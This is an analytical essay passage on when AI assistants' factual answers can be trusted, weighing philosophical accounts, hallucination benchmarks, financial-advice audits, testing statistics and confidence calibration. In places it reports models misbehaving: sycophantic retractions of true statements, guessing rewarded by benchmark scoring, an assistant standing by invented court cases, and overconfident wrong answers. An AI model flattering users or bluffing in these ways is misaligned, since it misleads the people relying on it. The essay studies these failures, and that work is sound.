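High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee knowledge. But Pritchard also claims that relying on something is appropriate only if it is safe, and the lottery counts against this. A ticket-holder who hasn't seen the result will go to work the next morning as usual. They are reasonably relying on having lost, although they don't know that they have. Tearing up the ticket would be foolish, though, because keeping it costs nothing and a mistake could cost a fortune. Whether it is reasonable to rely on something seems to depend on the odds and on how serious a mistake would be. A saver can reasonably act on a probable answer if being wrong would lose them only a few pounds. Pritchard's argument is therefore stronger as an account of knowledge than of when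 to act.

### Which questions a source is safe for

Pritchard considers generative AI unsafe because it hallucinates, sometimes inventing sources to support an invented claim. Human experts also give false answers, but they are either trying to be accurate or lying. He thinks a hallucinating model is doing neither, and he uses Johan Fredrikzon's term "epistemic indifference" for its lack of concern with truth. The model usually gives true answers because it has learned to imitate experts, but it can easily give false ones too, in ways that people do not expect.

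Because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, "easily" has a fairly literal meaning here. If the tokens that begin the correct rate and a wrong one are both fairly probable, a correct answer depends on a random draw, much like the lottery balls. On another question, the same model may put nearly all the probability on the correct answer and give it again however the user words the question.

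Pritchard nevertheless judges the source as a whole. His own newspaper example suggests judging each kind of claim separately. The newspaper is safe for lottery results because its staff check them carefully. If it also printed a wrong horoscope, that would not be evidence that the lottery results could easily be wrong. Likewise, an invented book reference does not show that an assistant could easily be wrong about the capital of France.

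Pritchard could reply that readers can tell a horoscope from a lottery result, while a chatbot's users often cannot tell which of its answers are fragile. He mentions systems that describe one image correctly but fail on another that looks identical to people, because some of the pixels differ. The study he cites, from 2019, predates current assistants, but questions that look alike to a user can also differ in ways that affect the answer. Magnus's questions about inductive risk and the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis would have looked equally ordinary to a newcomer, but ChatGPT could answer only the one about inductive risk well.

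It makes more sense, then, to ask whether a source is safe for a particular kind of question, provided that users can recognise the kind. An assistant is probably safe for questions about capital cities, but not for today's savings rates if it is answering from its training alone. Measured error rates help to identify the safe kinds, but they may not be enough for a user to know that an answer is correct. Unless something keeps the answers correct, as the newspaper's checks do, a 99% record is like the long odds against a lottery ticket winning.

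### Search and built-in checks

Web search, which Pritchard does not discuss, might do this for an assistant by tying its answer to the bank's current page. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI researchers, describes "deep research" systems that go further by comparing findings across several sources, checking their own intermediate reasoning and changing their plan when they find a conflict.

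A check of this kind is a useful backup only if it does not fail for the same reason as the original answer. Suppose a model gets a rate wrong one time in ten, and its check misses one wrong rate in ten. If the failures are independent, a wrong rate reaches the saver once in 100 answers. But if the check relies on the same outdated page that caused the model's error, a wrong rate can get through about once in ten answers, as often as with no check. If Jenkin is right that out-of-date websites caused ChatGPT's error about the deposit protection limit, checking those websites again would not have helped.

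Marchal and colleagues report that hallucinations persist and that models tend to be overconfident. They observe that current tests mostly check whether a claim traces back to a source and whether the citation is correct. They want systems to assess how trustworthy other sources of information are as well. In their view, current systems seek accuracy mainly as a means to something else, such as a reward in training.

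This is close to what Pritchard calls indifference, but an indifferent source can still be dependable, as the online shop's stock listing was for Magnus. Pritchard accepts that the customer can rely on the careless tax adviser because someone audits the adviser's work. An audit could presumably make up for a machine's indifference too.

Search and checks can therefore change whether an assistant deserves trust on particular kinds of question. Pritchard allows that AI could earn the trust people give to objects if developers fixed what makes it unsafe. An assistant that opens the bank's page, copies today's rate and links to the page comes much closer to earning that trust than one that answers from memory. But it may still misread the page, and the saver cannot rule this out without opening the link.

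### What a retraction shows

To support his claim about indifference, Pritchard says that the model usually withdraws a false statement as soon as a user points it out. He infers that the model was neither confused nor trying to deceive, since a deceiver would be more likely to stand by the statement.

The inference about confusion is weak, because people who have honestly misremembered something also tend to concede immediately when challenged. Models also do not always concede. For example, ChatGPT stood by its invented court cases when a lawyer asked about them.

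More importantly, Pritchard mentions only retractions of false statements, which one would expect whether or not the assistant is sensitive to truth. We also need to know what it does when a user challenges a true statement. Suppose the saver tells the assistant that its rate for account B is wrong, when the rate is correct. If the assistant withdraws true statements as readily as false ones, its retractions don't depend on whether the statements are true (an example of sycophancy), which supports Pritchard. If it defends the true statements and withdraws the false ones, it has some sensitivity to truth, which counts against him.

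The reason for the retraction matters too. An assistant may withdraw a rate because the user sounded annoyed, or because it searched again and found the bank's page. Marchal and colleagues count readiness to revise beliefs as a virtue, which fits only the second case.

A model may be right to retract an answer when challenged, but that does not make the original answer safe to rely on. A saver who sees nothing wrong with the interest rate the model gave will not challenge it, and so will not see the retraction.

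### Other standards for trusting an AI

Some philosophers think that a strong record of accuracy can justify deferring to an AI under certain conditions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) begins with the most deferential view, preemptionism, which holds that an authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is that if a system is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's opinion will tend to make the result less accurate.

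Lange rejects preemptionism for AI. An impressive record can lead users to wrongly assume that a system has already taken into account everything they know. The system may also make a mistake without showing any hesitation that would warn them. And if it gives no reasons, users who discard their own are left with none. He proposes that users count an answer as one reason among their others.

Under Lange's rule, users should defer to a system of proven superiority unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The last exception applies if the saver expects to need the money after ten months and has not told the assistant.

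Lange concludes that few current AI systems qualify. Medical imaging tools can come close if their task is narrow, their clinical validation is rigorous and clinicians can question odd results. A general assistant would have trouble qualifying as an adviser on savings accounts, because a saver is unlikely to find that anyone has validated it for that purpose.

For general assistants, Lange's advice is about as cautious as Pritchard's. But if a system had proved highly accurate in a narrow domain, Lange could allow users to defer to it, while Pritchard would first want to know whether its correct answers were fragile. Lange's rule protects users only if they notice that one of the conditions holds, which a novice may not know enough to do.

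On Rico Hauswald's functional account (2025), as Bell describes it, an epistemic authority is anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that people should believe the claim. An AI could therefore qualify without believing or intending anything. Bell objects that tree rings would qualify too, since they indicate a tree's age, and that the account reduces authority to mere reliability. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by contrast, denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are.

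Bell's objection matters for deciding what to call an authority. It matters less to someone who wants to know a tree's age, because counting the rings is a good way to find out. Hauswald's definition leaves open the more practical question of how strong an indication must be before people should believe it. Pritchard would answer that it must be safe. Hauswald's account can therefore exempt AI from the belief condition without showing that any particular assistant deserves belief.

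In the talk *Credible LLMs*, Löschke (2025) proposed that AI systems that give expert advice should be credible as well as trustworthy. For him, a trustworthy adviser acts out of goodwill and considers everything that bears on the person's good. A credible adviser knows their field, is committed to the truth, and provides information for the person to weigh. Since an AI has no goodwill or commitments, Löschke translates the commitment to truth into rules for how it should behave. It should not nudge people towards a particular choice, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to have expertise it lacks, and it should say where its information has gaps.

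Requiring a source to admit gaps could make it safer. A system that declines to state a rate when it cannot find the bank's page will answer fewer questions, but its answers are less likely to be guesses. Löschke's standard also suits a saver who wants the facts about both accounts and would rather choose for themselves. It is less suitable for a saver who doesn't know which facts matter, because that person needs an adviser who considers their whole situation.

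Marchal and colleagues ask for competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. They write mainly about future systems that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. A system is competent, in their sense, if it has met an agreed standard in a domain before developers deploy it widely. The tests should cover whether it can tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and whether its knowledge stays current. For example, a system that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Church's views.

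Falsifiability means presenting claims so that people can find out if the claims are wrong. A system should be able to list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources and say when its conclusion would no longer hold. Suppose savings account A pays 4.5% in the first year and 2.25% afterwards, while B pays 4.2% throughout. On £10,000, A is £30 ahead after one year, but B is about £173 ahead after two. An assistant that gives these figures, says where it found the rates and adds that A is better for anyone withdrawing within a year gives the saver several things to check. An assistant that only recommends B leaves the saver less to check, although its recommendation may be equally good.

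The virtues on the list include truthfulness and honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Marchal and colleagues take a functionalist view, so a system that reliably behaves this way has these virtues whatever its inner states are. Pritchard would say such a system still does not deserve the trust people give to persons, but might deserve the trust they give to objects. The framework describes what developers should aim for and does not certify any current assistant. According to the paper, the written reasoning of current models does not meet its standard for falsifiability.

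### What depends on the dispute

Suppose a saver believes that account B pays 4.2% only because the assistant said so, and the assistant happens to be right. Pritchard's view implies that the saver does not know the rate. Hauswald's implies that they should believe it if the assistant is a strong enough indicator, and Lange would let them defer if the assistant had proved itself on such questions and none of his exceptions applied. The saver earns the same interest whichever view is correct. The difference matters more if a relative asks whether B definitely pays 4.2%, because someone who vouches for a rate is expected to know it.

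For Lange, enough evidence that an AI is accurate in a domain could justify deferring to it there. But Pritchard would also need to know what keeps the answers correct, so a benchmark score alone could not satisfy him.

The question matters much less to a saver who is willing to open the bank's website. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI if they combine it with independent support, and he recommends watching for hallucinations and checking its output. Lange and Löschke want people to weigh an answer together with their other reasons, and Marchal and colleagues want answers that people can audit. All of them would accept a saver using the assistant to find account B and then confirming its rate in the bank's terms.

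None of this protects the saver from the accurate but steered answer, which doesn't mention that A's bonus ends. Every statement in that answer could be safe. Pritchard's silent car salesman also withholds information from his customer, but the safety test Pritchard applies to objects covers only whether the information could easily have been false.

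## Estimating accuracy for a given kind of question

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, has done well in some tests of accuracy and badly in another. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate when Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test of factual knowledge in November 2025. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, put questions about British public services to eleven models, and Haiku had the highest average score. But Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that Haiku failed 82% of the time in a test of financial questions, the worst result of the free models.

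These results can all be correct because the tests covered different subjects and used different marking rules. The first gave credit for declining a question instead of answering it wrongly, the second gave partial marks, and the third failed any answer that left out something it required. A saver who wants to know how likely an answer is to be right needs an accuracy figure for questions like their own.

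### Choosing the class of questions

Philosophers who study knowledge call the difficulty of choosing a class the generality problem. It is a problem for theories that count a belief as justified if it comes from a reliable process, because every process fits many descriptions and each description has its own success rate. When the saver asks what account B pays today, the question is about money, but also about British savings rates and about one bank's rate this week. An assistant could do well on the first class and badly on the last. If the saver narrows the class until it contains only this one answer, the accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and they can't tell which without checking the answer.

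If a class of questions is too broad, the measured accuracy depends mostly on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 95% of questions about general savings advice but only 40% of questions about current interest rates. It would score 84% on a test with 80 advice questions and 20 rate questions, and 51% if those numbers were swapped. Neither score helps someone who wants to know a current rate. It makes sense to split a class wherever there is reason to think accuracy differs between its parts, and to stop when a further split would leave too few questions to test.

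One reason to estimate accuracy separately for different kinds of question is that people have written more about some subjects than others. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that a model fresh from pre-training makes errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it would wrongly sort statements into valid and invalid. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, so it sorts spellings well and rarely misspells. Birthdays have no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others never appeared. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them often.

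This result applies to models before their later training, and repetition doesn't explain every error. Models have often invented references even though books and articles are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store references. Still, later tests fit the general pattern. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the quality of answers in the public services test varied especially for specialised and less common questions. A question about a small building society's rate is likely to be harder than one about the rate on a well-known account.

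Recent changes cause separate problems, as the new deposit protection limit did in Jenkin's test. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed policy changes. False claims can also be too new for a model to have learned that they are false. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake content circulating online, and several repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections.

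Rules also differ between and within countries. Several chatbots gave Full Fact a single answer where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation that took part in the public services test, reports that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrongly told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland. Location may matter less for news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, found that assistants misrepresented news in every language and territory tested.

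The wording of a question can change the answer too. The annual allowance for an Isa, a British tax-free account, is £20,000. When Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 allowance, ChatGPT accepted the wrong figure and gave advice that might have broken the tax rules. So a good record on neutrally worded questions may not extend to questions that contain a mistake. The format of the prompt can also affect accuracy. When Majithia and colleagues repeated their test after showing each model three sample questions with answers, the average score rose for five models and fell for six.

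Questions with several interacting parts are harder. In the financial test, accuracy averaged 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Free models also failed more often than paid ones, 63% of the time compared with 49%, according to Randall.

Finally, a test of what a model recalls is a poor guide to the accuracy of an assistant that searches the web. The saver's class might then be questions about current rates on British savings accounts, asked in one plain sentence, on the free version of ChatGPT with search on. Probably nobody has published an accuracy figure for exactly that class, but the saver can look for a figure for the most similar class and consider how the two differ.

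### Why models guess

An assistant that doesn't know a rate could say so, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models often guess instead because of how developers train and test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of somebody's birthday can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining, so guessing is always the better policy. They examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

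The remedy they propose is to tell the model that a wrong answer costs points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and the test's designer wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer should then be *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with confidence *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *t*.

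For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75% the two choices are equally good. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which appears to be a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from about 67%. The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, uses 3.)

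The 2026 paper also shows that the usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, can hide a large difference in error rates. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score about −46 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −210, both worse than the zero they would have scored by declining every question.

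They then tried to reduce errors on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, and the system declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Many users would accept that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, the same method improved every model's score.

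It is harder to know how much of the guessing in current assistants comes from this incentive. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions despite it, so developers can evidently train models to resist it. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and blaming the benchmarks everyone uses is convenient for a developer, but the arithmetic is still correct.

A user can try the idea by asking the assistant to give a rate only if it is at least 90% sure. In the *Nature* experiments, models nearly always declined more often when the instructions set a higher threshold. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still scored below zero when they answered in the ordinary way, so they were much too confident.

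### Tests that count declined answers

Some newer benchmarks report wrong and declined answers separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. It gives each model three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it gets wrong, rather than declining or answering only partly. The net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores declined ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

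Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 22% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, would then be 22 out of 32, or nearly 70%. A reader could easily mistake that for the share of all its answers that were false.

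| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 7% |

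The last column matters most to someone who already has an answer. On questions like these, about one in four of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Fable gave more correct answers, so someone who could easily check them might still prefer it. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Fable's score would drop to nearly zero and Carbon's only to about 45.

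A model with a low hallucination rate isn't necessarily useful. On the previous version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on that version, 44. That score can't be compared with Carbon's 54, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

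OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy on open-ended questions will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. A model can still avoid giving false answers to these questions by declining to answer. The saver should therefore want an assistant that answers accurately about current rates and declines when it can't find a rate.

### Reading an audit

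An audit in *BMJ Open* found that 49.6% of 250 chatbot answers to health questions were problematic. The researchers designed their prompts to provoke errors, so the result helps show how chatbots fail under pressure, but not how often they fail on the questions patients usually ask. "Problematic" may also cover more than false statements. The models dated from February 2025, so people using chatbots in October 2026 are mostly using different ones.

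With 250 independent answers, chance alone could shift an accuracy estimate near 50% by about 6 percentage points either way. A different choice of prompts could shift it much further.

The September 2026 finding that chatbots fail 57% of financial questions needs similar care. It comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), which tested 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Saturn asked 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages, debt and tax, five times each. The 57% is an average that excludes one model its developer has since retired. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time. The models were current or nearly current, which makes the study more relevant to savers than most studies.

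Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. According to Randall, incomplete answers made up at least 55% of the failures and invented rules made up 6.1%. So about 3.5% of all answers failed because of an invented rule, far less than the overall failure rate of 57% but still worrying. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reports that one model claimed graduates could stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. In fact, moving could raise their monthly repayments.

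The omissions can do harm. The accurate but steered answer about accounts A and B would fail under Saturn's standard if the required points included the end of A's bonus. But a strict standard also fails a good answer that leaves out one minor deadline. Randall gives no score for human advisers on the same questions, and some of them would presumably miss points too. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has an interest in how consumer chatbots compare.

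Which? used a more lenient standard when it asked five free AI tools 15 common questions about personal finance. Its researchers gave each answer up to 20 marks for each of five qualities, including accuracy and usefulness. An answer with one missing figure would lose a few marks under this scheme but fail Saturn's test completely. The tools tended to do better on simpler questions, as in Saturn's test.

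The public services test, published in February 2026, is much larger. Majithia and colleagues collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from them. The questions imitate people asking for advice online, and each has an imaginary asker with a stated age, education and region. The researchers tested most of the eleven models on 7,355 of the questions, but tested four OpenAI models, including ChatGPT 5.2, on only 500.

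Without sample answers, average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1. Most answers scored higher than that, and some scored much lower. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of very poor answers lowered the average. A user who has seen several good answers from such a system may not have seen a bad one yet. The models declined at most 1.4% of the questions, so the bad answers rarely came with a refusal or an admission of ignorance.

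For these scores, a second language model split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer. The score combines the share of claims that the reference supports with the number of supported claims relative to the number of facts in the reference, so it is not a percentage of right answers. This measure can miss an important omission. Suppose the reference contains three facts: A pays 4.5% in the first year, A pays 2.25% afterwards, and B pays 4.2%. If a model answers that A pays 4.5% now, that B pays 4.2%, and that A currently pays more than B, all three claims are supported. The answer would score a perfect 1, although it leaves out the fall in A's rate.

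The marking may also have been generous. Haiku's answers made about 17 more claims on average than the reference answers, and its score implies that the marking model accepted at least three-quarters of them. Majithia and colleagues checked a sample of 100 outputs by hand and found only minor differences from human marking, so the problem may be small. They add that government rules change constantly, so their reference answers will go out of date.

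Full Fact instead looked closely at a few questions. For ten weeks it asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day. For its first report, staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, judging whether they were accurate, open about uncertainty and sources, current, consistent and balanced. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive political questions. But some changed their answers from one day to the next, and one broke off from a coherent answer. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate for British public affairs, but repeating them daily shows whether good answers persist, which a single large test would miss.

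### Running a test at home

Someone who often asks the same kind of question can measure how accurately the model answers it. They first need a set of such questions whose answers they can check independently. For savings rates, that could mean choosing 30 accounts at random from a comparison site and copying each rate, with any bonus and conditions, from the bank's own page on the same day. Choosing only well-known banks would make the test too easy. Writing down beforehand what counts as a right answer also helps, since it's easy to forgive a missing bonus period after reading an otherwise good reply.

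The tester next asks each question in a new conversation, worded as it would be in ordinary use, with the same version of the assistant and the same search setting every time. A few questions should have no correct answer, such as one about the rate on an account that doesn't exist, to test whether the assistant declines when it should. The tester then records right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

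Marking should be blind, meaning that the marker doesn't know which assistant produced which answer. A friend can remove the names and shuffle the answers before marking begins. Even if there is only one assistant, a marker with no opinion about it is likely to be fairer than one who strongly favors it.

Even if the assistant gets all 30 questions right, it may still sometimes make mistakes. If its true error rate is *e*, and each question is an independent draw from the class, the chance of 30 right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)³⁰. A perfect result would be surprising with an error rate of 10%, where that chance is about 4%, but fairly ordinary with an error rate of 5%, where it is about 21%. The 95% limit is the error rate at which the chance falls to 5%, which here is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick approximation of this limit, so no errors in 300 questions gives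 a limit of about 1%.

A small test can show that an assistant is unreliable more easily than it can show that one is reliable. If the error rate were 1%, two or more errors in five questions would happen only about once in a thousand tests, so the saver could reasonably stop testing after that result. Three errors in 30 would leave more doubt, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 27%.

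Repeating the questions on other days is worthwhile, because a single run may have been lucky. But asking 30 questions ten times is less informative than asking 300 different questions. If the assistant has learned one wrong rate, it may repeat the error in all ten runs, and the repetitions add no information about accounts outside the test. Saturn's 10,000-plus responses likewise came from only 121 questions.

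The test isn't worth the trouble for the saver with two accounts to compare, because looking up 30 rates takes much longer than opening two banks' websites. It makes more sense for a debt charity whose staff look up the same kind of rule every day, or for somebody who manages a large family's savings. How low the error rate needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### When the model changes

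The 9.5% limit applies only if the system answering the next question is the same one that answered the 30 test questions. After a model update, the test no longer sets a limit on the error rate, because the new version did not produce those answers. The Open Data Institute notes that new models and updates now arrive every week.

Even a small change in instructions that the user cannot see may affect how often a model is wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions plainly, it got 20.8% wrong. When they told the same model that only right answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess, it got 76.7% wrong and declined to answer 1.5%. An operator could add or remove a similar instruction in the hidden text that precedes each conversation, and test results from the week before would then be out of date.

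It therefore helps to record the date, model name and settings with each result, and to keep the questions. After an update, the tester can look up the correct answers again, since the rates will have changed too, and then repeat the questions. If the model's name hasn't changed, repeating a handful of the questions every few weeks may reveal a large drop in accuracy but would probably miss a small one.

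## What confidence, explanations and citations reveal

An accuracy figure describes a class of answers. If an assistant gets 60% of savings rates right, a saver still doesn't know whether the rate on their screen is correct. Possible clues include how confident the answer sounds, what reasons it gives and which sources it cites. All of these would be evidence if they came from a human adviser, but some are much weaker evidence than they look when they come from a language model.

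### Hedges and confident wording

A friend who says that account B "probably" pays more is expressing some doubt, although it's hard to tell how much. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as being polite to a boss. But a friend who sounds certain risks losing credibility, because listeners stop believing a confident speaker who turns out to be wrong and are more forgiving of one who hedged.

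Training seems to encourage AI assistants to sound certain. Ulmer and colleagues describe earlier work which found that the models that predict raters' preferences during training scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. They also describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review showed chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge had accompanied a wrong answer, nearly nine in ten wrong answers would have had no hedge.

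Confident wording carries a little information in some models. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, put 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to three models in five languages and prompted them to include a phrase expressing how sure they were. When OpenAI's GPT-4o used a strong phrase, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It was slightly more accurate with strong phrases than with weaker ones. For two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the strength of the phrase made no significant difference to accuracy. (All three models date from 2024, so these error rates say little about current assistants.)

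The phrases also followed the habits of each language's speakers. Japanese speakers hedge a lot, and 59% of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese were weak ones like "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong. A hedge may therefore reflect the language of the question as much as uncertainty about the answer.

To find out how people read such phrases, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English, with only the opening words of a model's reply. They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying these rates by GPT-4o's error rates suggests that, out of every 100 strongly worded answers, people would rely on about 7 wrong ones in English and about 12 in Japanese. The estimate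 is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. Participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra hedging.

People tend to rely even more on plain statements with no expression of confidence. Models usually answer this way unless someone asks how sure they are.

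### Stated percentages

The saver could ask the assistant for a percentage instead. That number can look like the result of a calculation, but the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it studied had an internal signal that tracked their accuracy well, but that their stated confidence depended on a separate, almost unrelated signal. Calibration became four to seven times better when the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal, but a user can't do this in an ordinary chat window.

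Some models nevertheless state their confidence fairly accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each answer's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so a lower average is better.

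Guessing at random and always saying 25% would give an average of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged 0.367, and nearly all its percentages were either around 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both averaging 0.103, though Opus 4.6's percentages were slightly too low on all four types of question. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, so the best models were about as good as this one person at judging their own answers, at least on these rather unusual questions.

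A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence percentages don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has no calibration error if it states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though its right and wrong answers then carry the same percentage.

### Correcting for overconfidence

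Suppose a user has recorded 100 answers that an assistant gave with 90% confidence, and finds that 72 were right. The user can correct for this gap of 18 percentage points by reading "90%" as 72% in future. They would need a separate record for each level of confidence, because answers given at 60% might have a different gap or none. The 72% is also approximate, since with 100 answers chance alone could move it by about 9 points either way.

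The correction improves the average Brier score of these answers from 0.234 to about 0.202. It does not show which 28 answers are wrong, because all 100 now have the same stated confidence, 72%.

Reading the assistant's "90%" as 72% may also fail on another topic. Suppose 60 of the 100 answers were general savings advice, of which 54 were right, and 40 were about current interest rates, of which 18 were right. Overall accuracy was 72%, but it was 90% on general advice, where the assistant's stated confidence needed no correction, and only 45% on interest rates, where even 72% would be far too high.

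Real models show differences at least as large. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026), of the company Toryx, gave leading models a simple quiz of 34 questions about charts and tables, each in three variants. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set a far harder task. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. It then tried to solve them. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained, of which the model had solved 9.

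| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, chart quiz | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chart quiz | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, unsolved maths problems | 61.7% | 10.3% | +51.4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages needed no correction on the chart quiz, but someone who assumed the same for the maths problems would have been badly wrong. The comparison is imperfect because Sol Ultra predicted its success on the maths problems before starting them, while the quiz asked for confidence in a finished answer. Fable's average confidence on the quiz was 89%, and subtracting 18 points would have given 71%, but it got 97% right.

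The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can change even when the questions stay the same. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in several imaginary situations, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect answering an interrogator. The situation affected how well both the models' percentages and their hedges matched the truth, and the calibration error was as high as 44% in some tests. A correction worked out in one kind of conversation might therefore fail when an operator's hidden instructions give the assistant a different role.

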